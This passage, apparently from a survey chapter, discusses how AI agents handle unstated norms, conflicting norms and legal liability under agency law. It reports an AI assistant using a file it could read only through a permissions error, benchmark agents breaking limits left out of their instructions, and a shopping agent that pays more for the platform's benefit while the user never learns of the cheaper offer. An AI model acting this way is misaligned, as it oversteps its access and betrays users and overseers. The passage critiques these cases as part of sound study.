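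Levine and colleagues tested four models on 240 cases involving AI agents. In the 120 easy cases, the affected people would agree that the rule should be followed. In the 120 hard cases, a minor breach would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protected. When instructed to follow rules, the models did well on the easy cases and badly on the hard ones. When instructed to simulate a negotiation, they were nearly perfect on both but wrote the most text. When allowed to choose between the two methods, they had intermediate results.

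This is weak evidence that models can supply unstated terms. The cases include the relevant rule, and the researchers defined the correct answer as the one that benefits everyone. The negotiation prompt has the model look for that answer and ignore prior assumptions about rights.

Some of the answers are also debatable. In one hard case, a permissions error lets an AI assistant read a file in an absent colleague's restricted folder, and the file would help win a $1 million grant. The answer marked correct is to use the file, although the colleague has consented only in the agent's simulation. Many employers would disagree, because an agent that reasons this way could justify ignoring almost any access limit when the stakes are high.

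AM-Bench, discussed earlier, is a more direct test. The agents it tested nearly always broke limits that the instructions left out, so a designer can't yet count on an agent to fill in the missing limits.

### Conflicting and missing norms

Norms differ between communities and can conflict within one. Edelman and colleagues describe automated moderators that enforce a ban on slurs against minority users who have reclaimed those words. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that the agent learn to read whatever norms apply where it is working. But a delivery robot affects customers, residents and drivers, who may disagree. A person who can't tell what others expect of her can consult a lawyer or go to court, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether AI agents will need specialized institutions for this. In the meantime, a designer can have the agent prefer actions that none of the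 affected groups would condemn, such as going around the vase, and ask for guidance when it finds none.

Norms can also have gaps because no human could do what the agent does. Custom lets anyone book a restaurant table, which works because one person can use only a limited number. Riedl and Desai describe bots that book tables and resell the reservations, which raises prices for diners and can leave the restaurant with empty tables. Levine and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if everyone acted in the same way. This test gives a reason to object to the bots even if no existing custom covers them, but its reliability depends on how well the agent predicts the consequences, which may be difficult for a new technology.

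A learned model of norms is another proxy, so a strong optimizer may find harmful actions that the model wrongly approves. Using the model only to veto actions removes the agent's incentive to maximize approval scores, but the model can still fail to veto a harmful action. The agent therefore also needs limits on how strongly it optimizes and what it is permitted to do.

### What legal liability can add

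When instructions are incomplete, the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others, gives an agent *implied authority* to do what she reasonably understands the task to require. If her principal asks her to send a document by overnight mail and doesn't name a carrier, she may choose one. But if he sets a limit of $100 and she spends $150 without authority, she owes the extra $50.

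She also has a *duty of loyalty*, which requires her to act for the principal's benefit. If he sends her to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and she finds them for $9,000, she can't keep the difference. This duty covers conflicts of interest that nobody listed in advance.

Riedl and Desai argue that developers should train AI agents to be loyal as well as helpful, honest and harmless. Suppose a user asks for an item costing less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and for $450, but buys it at the higher price because the platform has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item within her limit and may never learn of the cheaper offer. A chain of command that puts the platform above the user could allow this.

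Software can't pay a fine or go to prison, so liability has to fall on the people or companies behind it. This gives them a reason to pay for testing and safeguards. But Hadfield and Koh point out that few legal systems hold people liable for events they could not foresee or prevent. A principal is also usually liable only for acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority. The first limit is a particular problem for incomplete objectives, because the harms that designers leave out are often ones they did not foresee. The second is hard to apply when the instruction is as general as "go make $1 million".

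Hadfield and Koh discuss requiring each AI agent that makes contracts to have a registered human or company that is accountable for everything the agent does. Another option is to make the agent a legal person, like a corporation, with assets that a court can seize. But an agent with $10,000 can't compensate the victims of $1 million in damage, and the threat of seizure deters an agent only if its objective depends on keeping its assets. A delivery agent rewarded only for speed and reliability has no reason to protect its bank balance unless it needs the money to make deliveries.

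Liability works best when money can repair the harm. Banks can often reverse an online purchase that exceeded an agent's authority, but money can't undo an injury. For more dangerous work, Hadfield and Koh suggest that governments may need to license agents and require special training before they operate in fields such as finance or critical infrastructure. Licensing can prevent harm instead of compensating for it, but regulators would have to decide what to test, and they could also leave something out.
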